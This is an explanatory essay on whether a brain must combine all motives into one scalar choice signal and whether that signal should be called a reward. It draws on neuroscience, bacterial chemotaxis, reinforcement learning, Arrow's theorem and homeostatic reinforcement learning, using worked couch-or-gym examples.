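# Whether one final signal must weigh all motives in a decision, and whether that signal is a reward

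## The question, and the words it is asked in

Action selection is the process by which an animal, a person or a machine settles on one behaviour when several are possible. A person with a free evening can watch television or go to the gym, but not both at once, and researchers disagree about what happens in the brain just before the person does one of them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms and what they imply for AI safety, argues that all the motives bearing on the choice must combine into one all-things-considered signal. Other writers think that separate motives can compete without any such signal. People who accept the signal also disagree about what to call it, and some deny that it is a reward or a utility function.

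Even this small decision involves many motives. Television is immediately pleasant and takes almost no effort, while the gym takes a good deal. Vassena and Gottlieb (2025), in *There's no such thing as a free lunch*, argue that a theory of motivation has to count the costs of a behaviour as well as its benefits. The gym's health benefits also arrive late. The neuroscientist Emily Falk, whose book is reviewed in American Scientist, writes that thinking about one's future self activates the same brain area as thinking about other people, so benefits to that future self count for less than immediate pleasures. She suggests listening to an audiobook on the treadmill, which adds an immediate pleasure to going to the gym. Company can also matter (a friend at the gym, a partner on the sofa), as can hunger and tiredness. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, adds two more motives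 from his own version of the example: going would keep a New Year's resolution, and the gym is loud, cold and smelly.

A drive is a source of motivation that serves one kind of need or concern, such as hunger, rest or company. Drives and motives do not correspond one to one. The resolution might get its pull from a wish for admiration, worry about illness, or both, and a sudden interest in television might come mostly from tiredness.

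### Couch or gym

In the spring of 2022 a reader commented on Byrnes's post *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. The reader suspected that human values come from several modular systems that evolved at different times, perhaps an old one that rewards sugary food and a later one that rewards high status. The reader understood Byrnes to believe instead in a "singular reward signal".

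Byrnes answered with the example of choosing between sitting on the couch and going to the gym. He wrote that "my brain needs to do one thing versus another", so something has to weigh the considerations against each other and produce an answer. He thought a single reward signal would do this, and wrote, "I haven't heard any other solution that makes sense to me."

Byrnes calls the singular signal one solution to the problem and does not claim to have proved that no other exists. His case would weaken if somebody described a second mechanism that works. He imagines a bacterium that swims in a straight line and now and then tumbles into a new random direction. It needs to find food and avoid toxins. It could do both by merging its measurements into a single score for how well things are going, and tumbling more often when the score falls. Byrnes asks whether readers can think of a way to do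 both without merging the measurements. He can't, though he warns that he knows little about bacteria and that the example is theoretical speculation.

He also allows for plurality earlier in the process. In his theory, the brain holds many learned predictors, each forecasting one particular thing, such as whether the current thought will lead to food. In his reply, he concedes that one could regard such a predictor as an independent value system "of sorts", but doubts that this is a helpful way to look at it. So he and the reader disagree only about whether the many signals have to be combined into one quantity before the person gets up from the couch.

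A single signal can lead an agent to divide its time among many things, so the fact that people do this is not evidence against one. In the reply, Byrnes points out that a designer could give an agent the reward log(eating) + log(social status). A logarithm grows more and more slowly, so each further unit of eating adds less reward than the one before. Suppose the agent has ten hours, and each hour yields one unit of whichever good it pursues. Nine hours of eating and one of status give log 9 + log 1, about 2.2, while five hours of each give log 5 + log 5, about 3.2, so the agent divides its time.

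Byrnes kept to this picture in *Re SMTM: negative feedback on negative feedback* (2025), which criticises Slime Mold Time Mold, pseudonymous authors who think that separate feedback loops vote on actions. His example is another evening at home, with a choice between going out for a meal and staying in to watch television. On his account, the brain compares the two plans, each with advantages and disadvantages, and each drive gives the person a pro tanto reason, meaning one that counts for something without settling the matter. The drive to save energy favours staying in, unless the person is restless, in which case it favours going out. Hunger favours going out, but other considerations can easily outweigh slight hunger.

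### Four jobs

"Signal" is ambiguous here because it could refer to a quantity that does any of four jobs. When a person goes to the gym, the brain has to choose the act and carry it out, and it may learn from how the visit went. An observer may also want to summarize what the person tends to prefer. One quantity might conceivably do all four jobs, but showing that it must do one of them doesn't show that it does the others.

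A decision is carried out through a final common path, the last stage that all competing influences must pass through to produce behaviour. The phrase comes from the physiology of movement. Byrnes explains it with motor neurons, the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Many brain systems affect these neurons in complicated ways, but the signal that reaches a muscle completely controls what the muscle does. Nobody in the debate denies this. But a walk to the gym uses many muscles, so the physiologists' final common path carries a long list of commands rather than a scalar, which is a single number.

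Byrnes applies the phrase to decisions rather than muscles. He uses it for the brain signal that, in his theory, evaluates each thought. He means only that the signal departs from one point, since the calculation behind it involves systems all over the brain. Falk describes influences meeting in a similar way in Scientific American's *To Make Better Choices, Understand How Your Brain Processes Values*. In her account, the brain's valuation system takes input from the parts of the brain that deal with emotion, the self and other people's thoughts, and gives each option a subjective value. The person then takes the option they expect to be most rewarding. Both Byrnes and Falk claim that the influences already meet while the brain is choosing, which evidence about motor neurons does not support by itself.

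The choice signal is the quantity by which a brain or a machine compares options at the moment of decision. Choosing a behaviour and carrying it out are different jobs, even when the same tissue is involved in both. *Guyenet On Motivation* (2018) quotes Stephan Guyenet's description of the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish, in which separate regions specialise in separate behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region gathers information about the surroundings and the state of the body, which sets the strength of its "bid" to a deeper structure, the striatum. Once the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, have let the behaviour through, the same region drives the muscles in the right pattern. When a predator is nearby, the bid for fleeing is very strong and the bid for nest-building is weak. The strengths of the bids are part of choosing, while the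 pattern of muscle contractions is part of carrying out the behaviour.

A training signal is any quantity that, after the event, changes how the agent will choose in future. If the person finds the gym dull and is less inclined to go next week, something in the brain has registered the dullness and changed that inclination. Falk's account includes this as its last step, when the brain compares the outcome of the choice with what it predicted. Byrnes makes the same distinction when he separates the "inference algorithm", which determines what the brain should do now, from the "learning algorithm", which determines how the brain should modify itself to do better later.

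A utility function summarises an agent's choices from outside. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximise the expected value of those numbers, which is their average weighted by probability. Suppose a flatmate sees a person choose the gym over television, television over washing up, and the gym over washing up. The flatmate can represent these choices with 3 for the gym, 2 for television and 1 for washing up, but 300, 2 and 1 would fit equally well. To pin down the distances between the numbers, the flatmate has to watch the person choose between gambles. If the person prefers an evening of television to a coin toss between the gym and washing up, the number for television must be above the halfway point between the other two. The flatmate can find a utility function by observing choices alone, so finding one does not show that the person's brain contains any of the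 numbers. If the person instead preferred washing up to the gym, the three preferences would form a circle, and no utility function could represent them.

The record also depends on how the observer keeps it. Redish, Schultheiss and Carter (2016) report in *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes* that different methods of measuring value produce incompatible rankings of the same goods. A flatmate who asked what the person would pay for each evening might therefore rank the evenings differently from one who simply watched. This makes it harder to infer a single internal quantity from behaviour, and is a good reason to keep the outside summary separate from the choice signal.

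### Reward, value and prediction error

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. *Introduction* (2018), the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines reward as a single number that the agent receives at each step. The agent's sole objective is to get as much reward as possible over the long run. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or, in some versions, from an action. Values therefore depend on rewards, but an agent that uses both makes its decisions by the values.

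Suppose television has a reward of 3 tonight and 0 tomorrow, while the gym has a reward of −1 tonight, because it is cold and loud, and 5 tomorrow. Television has the higher immediate reward, but the gym has the higher value, 4 against 3, so an agent with accurate values goes to the gym. Many versions of the theory also discount later reward, counting it at a fraction of its size. De Font Reaulx (2026) gives the usual definition of an ideal agent as one that maximises the expected discounted sum of reward. If tomorrow's reward counts for half, the gym is worth −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is less than television's 3, so the same agent watches television.

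Estimates go wrong, and the agent corrects them with the prediction error, the gap between what it expected and what came. If it expected 4 from the gym and got 6, and if it moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result, then

error = 6 − 4 = 2, and new estimate = 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2.

If the reward had been exactly 4, the error would have been zero and the estimate would not have changed, however welcome the 4 was. In this kind of agent, the error directly changes the estimate, and the reward matters through its effect on the error.

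Sutton and Barto point out that an agent's policy, the rule that takes it from situations to actions, is enough on its own to determine behaviour. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table that pairs a free evening with going to the gym. Some methods never estimate values. They run many fixed policies and carry the ones that collect the most reward, with random variations, into the next round. A single number guides this search, but a surviving policy need not compute any score when it selects an action. So training an agent with a single signal does not guarantee that it will use a single signal to choose. Conversely, Byrnes's imagined bacterium steers by a single score, and nothing in the example requires it to learn.

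The couch-or-gym reply uses "reward" in two senses. In the sentence about the couch, the reward signal decides what happens tonight, which makes it a choice signal. In the formula with the logarithms, a designer sets the reward so that the agent's habits come out balanced over time, which is closer to the textbook sense. Byrnes later described the brain signal in his account as a "funny mixture" of reward function and value function. De Font Reaulx instead treats the reward signal as evidence about some more basic quantity, which the agent aims at.

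Two questions need separate answers. The first is whether a creature that can do only one thing at a time needs a single choice signal, a scalar by which it compares, for example, watching television with going to the gym. The second is whether "reward" is the right name for that signal, if it exists, since the textbook already uses that word for the number the agent learns from.

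## Does having one body require one number?

A person can't be on the sofa and at the gym at the same time. The argument for a single choice signal starts from this limit on the body and concludes that the brain must weigh all motives in one signal. Most of the argument's problems are in that inference.

The physiologist Charles Sherrington gave an early version of the argument in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), and one of his examples was a dog's hind leg. An itch on the flank sets off a reflex that scratches with the leg, and a prick to the foot sets off a reflex that pulls the leg away. Both reflexes act through the same motor neurons, so the leg can't do both. A mixture could be worse than either, because opposing muscles would pull against each other at the joint. In *Affording Affordances* (2018), the philosopher David Spurrett summarises Sherrington as concluding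 that competing reflexes converge on a final common path upstream of the muscles, where one reflex gains control "as opposed to some combination or sum". So nothing in Sherrington's original case adds the itch to the prick.

David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea from muscles to whole behaviours in their 1975 paper "The behavioural final common path". An animal with one mouth can't feed and drink at once, so feeding and drinking compete for control of the animal much as two reflexes compete for a leg. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims in the cognitive and behavioural sciences*, cites their paper as an example of the further argument that a bottleneck in the control of the body makes it more likely that some unified representation of value helps determine which behaviour the animal performs.

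Byrnes's reply about the couch and the gym needs something stronger than "more likely". Written out in full, the argument from one body to one number has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A body can't carry out incompatible behaviours at the same time.
2. When motives favour incompatible behaviours, some process must settle which of them happens.
3. An animal does well only if that process is sensitive to how much is at stake for each motive.
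4. A brain can compare stakes of different kinds, such as thirst and danger, only by putting them on a single scale.
5. So the brain must give each option a single number on that scale, and the option with the highest number wins.

Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical brain stimulation, wrote in 1996 that for orderly choice "the utility of all competing resources must be represented on a single, common dimension". By orderly choice they meant choice that trades off gains and drawbacks efficiently, even when these differ in kind.

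### Several things at once

By definition, a body can't do incompatible things at the same time. How much of behaviour this covers is less obvious, since people can walk while chewing gum. Spurrett points out that incompatibility depends partly on the body and partly on its surroundings. A hungry and thirsty animal with food on one side of its head and water on the other has a conflict because it has only one mouth. Standing in a queue and sending an email were incompatible until people had phones that could send email. Sitting on the sofa at home and exercising at the gym are still incompatible because they happen in different places.

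The psychologist Amitai Shenhav, who thinks that one kind of value drives all motivated behaviour, also allows for this. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026), a write-up of a talk he gave in March 2026, reports his view that some outcomes compete while others are unrelated. For example, a person can have a conversation while drinking coffee. Shenhav's harder example is a parent who drives, adjusts the radio and talks to a child in the back seat. If outcomes compete separately for the hands, the eyes and the mouth, the body has several bottlenecks, and the argument so far would allow a separate number at each.

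A body that does several things at once can still be described as doing one thing at a time if each combination of activities counts as a single behaviour. Spurrett mentions that a student of behaviour can count "walking and chewing", "walking and not chewing" and "not walking and chewing" as three different behaviours. Exactly one item on a complete list of this kind happens at any moment. But the list grows quickly. Ten activities that a person can either do or not do give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A brain that scored every combination would need 1,024 numbers, while ten separate yes-or-no contests would need only ten. Counting combinations is useful to an observer, but it is not evidence that the brain does the same.

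Separate contests can't be entirely separate, though, because different actions use some of the same muscles. Picking fruit uses the fingers and the rest of the arm, and requires the legs to keep still. Running at full speed uses both arms and both legs. So the contest over picking fruit involves most of the body, the contest over gum involves the jaw, and the groupings of body parts change with what the person might do next. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed gate through which all behaviour passes. Spurrett says we should be "very wary" of inferring "strict and total" final common paths in animals with complex bodies. He thinks looking for one would be like looking for an exact finishing line in a control system that is spread out in space.

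He does accept local final common paths, and his best example is the eyes. A small set of muscles moves them, they can't look up and down at once, and the brain contains maps of the places they could look next. For larger movements, he expects only approximate paths, distributed across the brain's maps of the body.

Timing causes a further difficulty. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek, whose work Spurrett discusses, thinks that the brain selects an action and works out its details at the same time. On his view, several half-specified actions compete, and one may start before its details are settled. Someone might get up from the sofa before deciding what to do with the rest of the evening. There may then be no moment when the brain has finished weighing everything but has not yet begun to act.

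Spurrett still thinks the limits of the body matter a great deal. His commentary *Postcard from inside the black box* (2025) complains that psychologists who argue about motivation neglect the crucial fact that all tendencies to behaviour compete for the same finite set of degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move, such as the bend of an elbow. He also counts energy and time among the scarce means, so even an animal with a single thing to do has to settle when to do it and for how long. A person can still walk and chew gum at the same time, because two tendencies can draw on the same finite set without using the same part of it.

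Some decisions determine where the whole body goes. A person who goes to the gym can't do anything at home for an hour or two, so the choice between the couch and the gym suits the argument that one body requires one number unusually well. A theory built on that example might be right about how people choose where to spend an evening but wrong about activities they can do at the same time, such as drinking coffee and talking.

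### One act without one number

Suppose that the behaviours really are incompatible. Some process must then settle which one happens, if only by chance, but it needn't compare anything.

Spurrett's example is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them, because its body releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth, so it can't eat at all. This could be described as a trade-off in which the value of the offspring outweighs the value of the meal, but the slug doesn't compare the two, and no state of the slug represents eating the eggs as bad. A slug that happens to lay its eggs beside something nutritious therefore misses the meal, which Spurrett calls "leaving money on the table".

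A slightly more elaborate animal could follow a fixed order of priority: flee if a predator is close, otherwise drink if thirsty, otherwise eat. These two yes-or-no tests, with eating as the default, always select a single act without producing a score. But an animal that is a little thirsty and close to starving would drink when it should eat. To avoid that mistake, the process has to respond to how thirsty and how hungry the animal is. The argument therefore needs its premise about doing well, because the body's limits guarantee only that the animal will do one thing. The pressure towards a common scale comes entirely from requiring that act to be a good one.

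Even then, instead of a common scale, evolution or learning could in principle supply a table that lists the right act for every combination of needs. With two motives at ten levels each, the table has 100 entries. With ten motives, it has ten billion, and no animal lives long enough to learn them one by one. If the brain instead converts each motive's contribution to an option into common units, it needs only a rule for each motive and a way to combine the results. That difference is a good reason to expect a common scale in animals with many needs, but it doesn't justify the word "must" in Shizgal and Conover's sentence.

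Spurrett does not defend that "must". He claims that preferences can make selection efficient, where a preference is a brain state that represents a possible behaviour, or its outcome, as better or worse. He argues that final common paths favour preferences because these paths give preferences a natural place to operate. If part of the nervous system already filters out mechanically impossible combinations, the remaining options can compete there too. Evidence from eye movements supports him. In monkeys trained to choose by looking at targets, activity in the maps that control eye movements rose and fell with the amount of juice each movement was likely to earn. Spurrett suspects that sensitivity to preferences grew out of older systems for modulating movement.

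This is a persuasive account of where values might be compared. But the gate alone doesn't explain why values should decide what gets through, since a hormone could close the same gate. To explain that, Spurrett relies on the advantage of choosing well, as when a badly dehydrated animal drinks before eating, or leaves the water if a predator is dangerously close.

Spurrett's 2014 paper distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that an animal has a common currency, which helps locate the gap in the argument. They may mean that the animal's choices follow a pattern, so that an observer can arrange the options on a single scale and find its behaviour roughly consistent with that scale. Spurrett calls this an ultimate currency. Or they may mean that some part of the animal's machinery carries information about the values of options, and that the processes that select actions use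 this information. He calls this a proximal currency. The utility function that the flatmate inferred from watching is an ultimate currency, while the choice signal, if it exists, is a proximal one.

A conventional chess program has a proximal currency that anyone can inspect. It generates possible positions, gives each a number and uses the numbers to pick a move. Many birds show no sign of such a mechanism, yet the number of eggs they lay in a clutch is often close to what would maximise their lifetime reproduction. That number is a trade-off, because more chicks this year mean less food for each and may mean fewer chicks later. Spurrett sees little reason to think that rewarding or punishing a bird could change its clutch size. Natural selection may have set clutch size over many generations, leaving the individual bird with nothing to weigh.

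So orderly choice is evidence, though not proof, that an animal's brain contains a scale, to the extent that a scale explains the order better than the alternatives do. Spurrett lists two other kinds of argument for a proximal currency, the bottleneck argument that goes back to Sherrington and direct observation of the brain during choice, and notes that people contest all three. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines whose control layers override one another, much as the slug's hormone overrides its appetite, and argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require representations at all. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks we can explain the patterns in most non-human animals' behaviour without attributing anything like preferences to them. For humans, he suggests only that the brain implements preferences incompletely.

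### The trouble with an arbiter

Shenhav has an argument for a single value that doesn't depend on counting muscles. According to Hadi, an audience member named Eli Sennesh asked Shenhav early in the talk what rules out a brain with several objectives. Shenhav replied that people can value many things, judging wine along some dimensions and food along others, as long as all of them share one value code. He rejects fundamentally separate objectives that run in parallel, such as one process maximising utility while another maximises information. In his view, such a brain would have to meet very demanding conditions or rely on a homunculus to arbitrate. A homunculus is an imaginary little person inside the head whose own decisions would need explaining.

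Suppose one process in the brain seeks comfort and favours television, another seeks health and favours the gym, and a third decides between them. If the third process has an aim of its own, such as a good life overall, then that aim explains what the person does, and the brain has one final objective. If it has no aim and only trades comfort against health at some rate, such as two units of comfort for one of health, then that rate puts both goods on one scale. Shenhav makes the same complaint about the old division of the mind into a "hot" emotional system of value and a "cold" calculating one, since something would have to arbitrate between those as well.

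This improves on the argument from the body because it explains why a comparison would involve a common scale. But an arbiter could still be too simple to have aims or rates of exchange. The slug's hormone is one example, and a timer that alternated evenings between comfort and health would be another. Such devices make poor decisions when circumstances change, so Shenhav can fairly say that they don't account for human behaviour. His argument then depends, like the argument about the scale, on how well people choose.

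Hadi suggested a cleverer device, a recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other. Such a network can learn attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that it falls into from many different starting points. Suppose one pattern sends the person to the gym and another keeps them watching television. Motives, sights and memories all affect the network's activity, it settles into one of the patterns, and the person gets up or stays put. This requires no arbiter, and the network need not contain a part that reads off the value of each option.

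How far this avoids a single number depends on the wiring. If one cell stood for the gym and another for television, the total input to the gym cell would sum up everything in favour of going, and Byrnes could reasonably call that total a choice signal. If each behaviour is instead a pattern across thousands of shared units, no unit has to receive such a total. Some networks of this type, including the standard ones with symmetrical connections, still have a single quantity, called energy, that is defined for the whole network and never rises as the network settles. But no unit has to measure this energy or respond to it, so it is closer to Spurrett's pattern than to his machinery.

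Shenhav objected that such a network is a policy without values, and that it would need a response compiled in advance for every combination of environment and goal. He thought this might work for Atari games, but that even brushing one's teeth involves several goals at once and interruptions nobody could have prepared for.

This would be decisive against the table with ten billion entries, but it is less so against a network, because networks don't store a separate entry for each situation and a trained one can respond sensibly to new cases. The remaining disagreement is about how far that ability extends, which experiments could settle but reflection about bodies can't. There is some evidence that networks can do without central direction. A thesis by Li describes a model with attractor dynamics that updates using only local prediction and noise, yet can seek out reward, balance exploration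 against exploitation and adapt to drastic changes in its surroundings. This is a model rather than a brain, and it still seeks reward, but it weakens the claim that only a central comparison could produce sensible behaviour.

Shenhav also claims less than Byrnes in one respect. When Hadi summarised the theory as a set of inferences about states, actions and feelings, Shenhav added that the brain needn't work out the whole landscape of values. Individual outcomes can influence actions locally, and some of those outcomes never interact. He is therefore committed to one kind of number, but not to a single total. Byrnes thinks that one signal takes in everything bearing on the current plan. Shenhav's case against arbiters, even if it succeeds, shows only that the brain uses one kind of number, not that it has such a signal.

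### A bacterium between food and poison

Byrnes's challenge is to come up with a way for a bacterium to find food and avoid toxins without merging its measurements of the two. Biologists know a lot about how real bacteria handle both at once.

*Escherichia coli* swims in a random walk of runs and tumbles. The thesis *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria* describes how the cell biases this walk in a gradient of an attractant or a repellent, so that it migrates into a favourable region. Repellents include alcohols and fatty acids, though *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* notes that researchers have studied them less than attractants. The cell's five types of receptor feed a shared chemical pathway. They control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. Phosphorylated CheY drifts through the cell to the motors of the flagella, the filaments that propel it, and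 makes them turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. Otherwise the motors turn counterclockwise and the cell runs. More attractant lowers the level of phosphorylated CheY, which lengthens the runs, and more repellent does the opposite. The pathway also adapts to steady conditions, so the cell in effect compares current conditions with those a moment ago.

In a 1974 *Science* paper, "'Decision'-making in bacteria", Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent at the same time. The bacteria responded to whichever was present in the more effective concentration. Adler and Tso inferred that the cell sums the opposing signals and passes the result to the flagella. Researchers can also watch a flagellar motor by fixing a cell to glass by one flagellum, which makes the cell body spin instead. They can analyse the cell's response to a mixture as though one equivalent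 stimulus had caused it.

If a cell simply adds the effects of an attractant and a repellent, a strong enough repellent should outweigh the attractant. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attractant lowers the level of phosphorylated CheY by 3 units and the repellent raises it by 2. The net change is −1, and the cell keeps running towards both. If the repellent's effect doubles, the net change is +1, and the cell soon tumbles and heads elsewhere. *A mathematical model for Escherichia coli chemotaxis to competing stimuli* (2021) fitted the responses to an attractant and to the repellent nickel chloride, and correctly predicted that a population would reverse direction when the concentration of repellent doubled.

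Byrnes's guess about bacteria was a good one, since *E. coli* does merge its measurements before they reach the motor. His challenge about whether a bacterium has to work this way has an answer.

A cell could have two independent triggers, either of which can make it tumble. The food trigger fires on average 0.1 times a second while food is increasing and 0.5 times a second while it is decreasing. The toxin trigger fires on average 0.1 times a second while the toxin is decreasing and 0.5 times a second while it is increasing. When the cell swims towards food and away from the toxin, it tumbles 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 times a second, so a run lasts five seconds on average. When it swims away from food and towards the toxin, it tumbles once a second. If one improves while the other gets worse, it tumbles 0.6 times a second and a run lasts about 1.7 seconds. Over time the cell drifts towards food and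 away from the toxin, although the triggers share only the motor and the cell never combines the two measurements.

Byrnes could answer that the rate of tumbling is itself the merged score. An observer can calculate that rate, and a cell that added two chemical signals first could produce exactly the same runs with different machinery. But if the rate counts as the score, the claim that there must be a single number would hold for anything that does a single thing at some rate, and it wouldn't help a biologist decide what to look for inside the cell.

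In the real cell, it isn't clear whether phosphorylated CheY is a value or only a command to the motor. It comes close to meeting Spurrett's definition of a proximal currency, since its level carries information about whether conditions are improving, and the motor uses that information to select between running and tumbling. But some people will find it extravagant to speak of values in a microbe, and Lyon (2015) describes the idea that microbes might know their world, and not merely bump into it, as controversial but far from new. Another reason for doubt is that a high level of the molecule always means that the cell should tumble soon. The level never stands for how good one option is, to be compared with the level for another, because the cell doesn't represent several options at once.

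For *E. coli*, the difference between a motor command and a value hardly matters. Its only decision is how soon to tumble, so a single number is a complete command to the motor and could also be the value. A person needs a long list of muscle commands to go to the gym and a quite different list to stay on the sofa. If the brain scores these two plans, the scores must be separate from the commands, and a bacterium's chemistry can't show whether such scores exist.

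## Ways of combining motives, worked through on one decision

If a person's brain gives each option an overall score, it has to combine several motives to get that score, and it could do so in more than one way. It could also reach a decision without overall scores. Suppose the person is choosing between television, the gym and a café with a friend for the evening. Drives for rest, health and company each give every option a number. Positive numbers count for the option and negative numbers count against it. The numbers are invented.

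| | Rest | Health | Company | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 5 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gym | −3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Café | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 |

### Four rules

The simplest rule is to add up each row and choose the option with the highest total. The gym scores 4, television 3 and the café 2, so the person goes to the gym.

Another rule follows only the drive with the highest single score in the table. That score is the 5 for television under rest, so the person stays in. The harm to health would make no difference even if it were much larger. The lamprey's brain would work roughly like this if the strongest bid won.

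A rule of strict priority ranks the drives in a fixed order. An animal following such a rule might put fleeing first, drinking second and eating last. The highest-ranked drive determines the choice, and the lower ones only break ties. If rest comes first, the person watches television; if health comes first, they go to the gym; and if company comes first, they go to the café. Since the rule can produce any of the three choices, anyone who uses it to explain behaviour also has to explain the order.

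A majority vote compares the options two at a time and gives each drive one vote. Television beats the café because it is better for rest and health. The café beats the gym because it is better for rest and company. But the gym beats television because it is better for health and company. The results form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

The person will still do something this evening. Their brain could compare two options and then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with television and the café, television wins and then loses to the gym. If it starts with the café and the gym, the café wins and then loses to television. If it starts with the gym and television, the gym wins and then loses to the café. The person would therefore always do whatever came to mind last.

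Real people's preferences may sometimes go in circles too. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May argued from experimental evidence that utility theory doesn't fit individuals' preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because a utility scale can't represent circular preferences. This gives some support to the idea that several criteria compete inside one person without merging into a score. The support is limited because people can also produce circles by overlooking small differences between options.

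### Doubling one drive

If all the rest scores double, television gets 10 − 2 + 0 = 8, the café 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 and the gym −6 + 4 + 3 = 1. The gym falls from first place to last. A much smaller change would also keep the person at home, because television overtakes the gym once the rest scores grow by more than an eighth.

The doubling could describe a real change, such as a bad night's sleep. It could also mean only that somebody now measures rest in units half the size, in which case it shouldn't affect the decision. Adding therefore makes sense only if a unit of rest counts as much as a unit of health or company.

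The ranking of the totals doesn't depend on where each drive's zero lies, though. Adding 10 to every rest score raises all three totals by 10 and leaves the gym in front. The loudest-drive rule depends on the zeros as well as the units. Adding 2 to every company score makes the café's 6 the highest score in the table, although the differences in company between the options stay the same.

The majority vote produces the same cycle after the doubling, because television is still the best option for rest, the café second and the gym last. Strict priority also gives the same answers as before. Neither rule needs an exchange rate between rest and health, which is attractive if one doubts that the brain has one. But they avoid it by ignoring how much better one option is than another. When the café beats the gym in the vote, company favours the café by one point, 4 to 3, and health favours the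 gym by seven, but the vote counts both preferences equally.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a better voting rule would avoid the circle without needing comparable units. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can do this while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. He was concerned with societies, but his proof uses only the voters' rankings of the options, so it applies equally to drives if rankings are all that the drives supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out four of the conditions, and an earlier version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Social Ordering. Put in terms of drives, they are:

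- **Unrestricted Domain:** the rule can handle any coherent rankings that the drives might have.
- **Social Ordering:** the result always ranks the options and never contains a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every drive ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- **Non-Dictatorship:** no single drive's strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** how the result ranks two options depends only on how the drives rank those two.

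No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of drives. Majority voting breaks Social Ordering, as the evening example shows. Strict priority breaks Non-Dictatorship, since the top drive always determines the outcome.

A points system breaks the last condition. If each drive gives 2 points to its best option, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst, all three options tie at 3 points. If a duller television programme is also available, and every drive ranks it just below the original one, the points run from 3 down to 0. The original programme then gets 6 points, the gym 5, the café 4 and the dull programme 3. Adding a worse programme has broken the tie, and the person stays in to watch the original one.

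Adding up the scores avoids Arrow's result because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their rankings. Doubling the rest scores leaves the rankings unchanged but moves the highest total from the gym to television. This works only because the drives' scores are in comparable units. A rule that had to give the same answer however each drive's scores were separately rescaled could not use the difference between company's one point and health's seven.

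This is a better argument for a common scale than the one from the body's limits, but it doesn't prove that brains have such a scale, because a brain can break one of the conditions. For example, dictatorship by fear is sensible when a predator is close. Evolution may also have produced a method that works badly in rare cases.

The rankings that cause trouble might also never arise in a brain. Majority voting works well when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be lined up so that each voter ranks them lower the further they are to either side of its favourite. Suppose the person has already chosen the gym and only has to decide how long to stay. The drive for rest ranks 20 minutes first, the drive for company 45 and the drive for health 90. If these preferences are single-peaked, 45 minutes beats every other length in a majority vote.

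Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings behind Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked. When three options are arranged in a line, a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one last. In the evening example, the gym is worst for rest, the café for health and television for company, so none of them can go in the middle. Choices between quite different activities will often be like this, but choices about how much of one activity to do often won't.

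### One number and a mixed life

The gym has the highest total score tonight, and if the scores never change, it will have the highest total every night. People don't behave that way, but the problem is the assumption that the scores are fixed.

Byrnes's agent with the reward log(eating) + log(social status) also has a single total, but it divides its ten hours evenly between the two. Each extra moment spent on one adds to the total in inverse proportion to the time already spent on it, so the agent gains by moving time to whichever has had less, until both have had the same amount.

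The agent can get this result without planning the whole day. Suppose it has spent four hours eating and three gaining status. Another hour of eating would add log 5 − log 4, about 0.22, while another hour of status would add log 4 − log 3, about 0.29. If it always takes the larger gain, it moves back and forth between the two.

Without the logarithms, the agent would treat the same goods very differently. Suppose an hour of eating is worth 1.1 and an hour of status 1. Ten hours of eating are worth 11 and an even split is worth 10.5, so the agent eats all day. With the same weights on the logarithms, it spends 10 × 1.1/2.1 hours eating, about 5.24, which is only 14 minutes more than half the day. (If the weights are exactly equal, the linear agent has no reason to prefer any split to any other.)

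A designer chooses this curve of diminishing returns, so Byrnes's formula doesn't explain where it comes from. The formula also counts only hours, so it doesn't account for a person who ate plenty yesterday being hungry again today.

### Reward as progress towards a set point

In an animal, the body's own state could supply the curve. This is the idea of homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed from Clark Hull's theory of the 1940s that animals act to reduce their needs. Homeostasis is the process that keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each variable has a set point, its ideal level, and the animal's state at any moment is some distance from the whole collection of set points. An outcome is rewarding to the extent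 that it reduces this distance:

distance = (|gap₁|ⁿ + |gap₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m), and reward = distance before − distance after.

Keramati and Gutkin call the distance "drive", so in their theory the word covers all the needs together, while most writers use it for a single need.

If m and n are both 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 short of food. Its distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water would reduce this to √(3² + 3²), about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food would reduce it to √(4² + 2²), about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal does better to drink. After it drinks one unit, the two gaps are equal and another unit of either gives a reward of 0.64, so water has become less rewarding.

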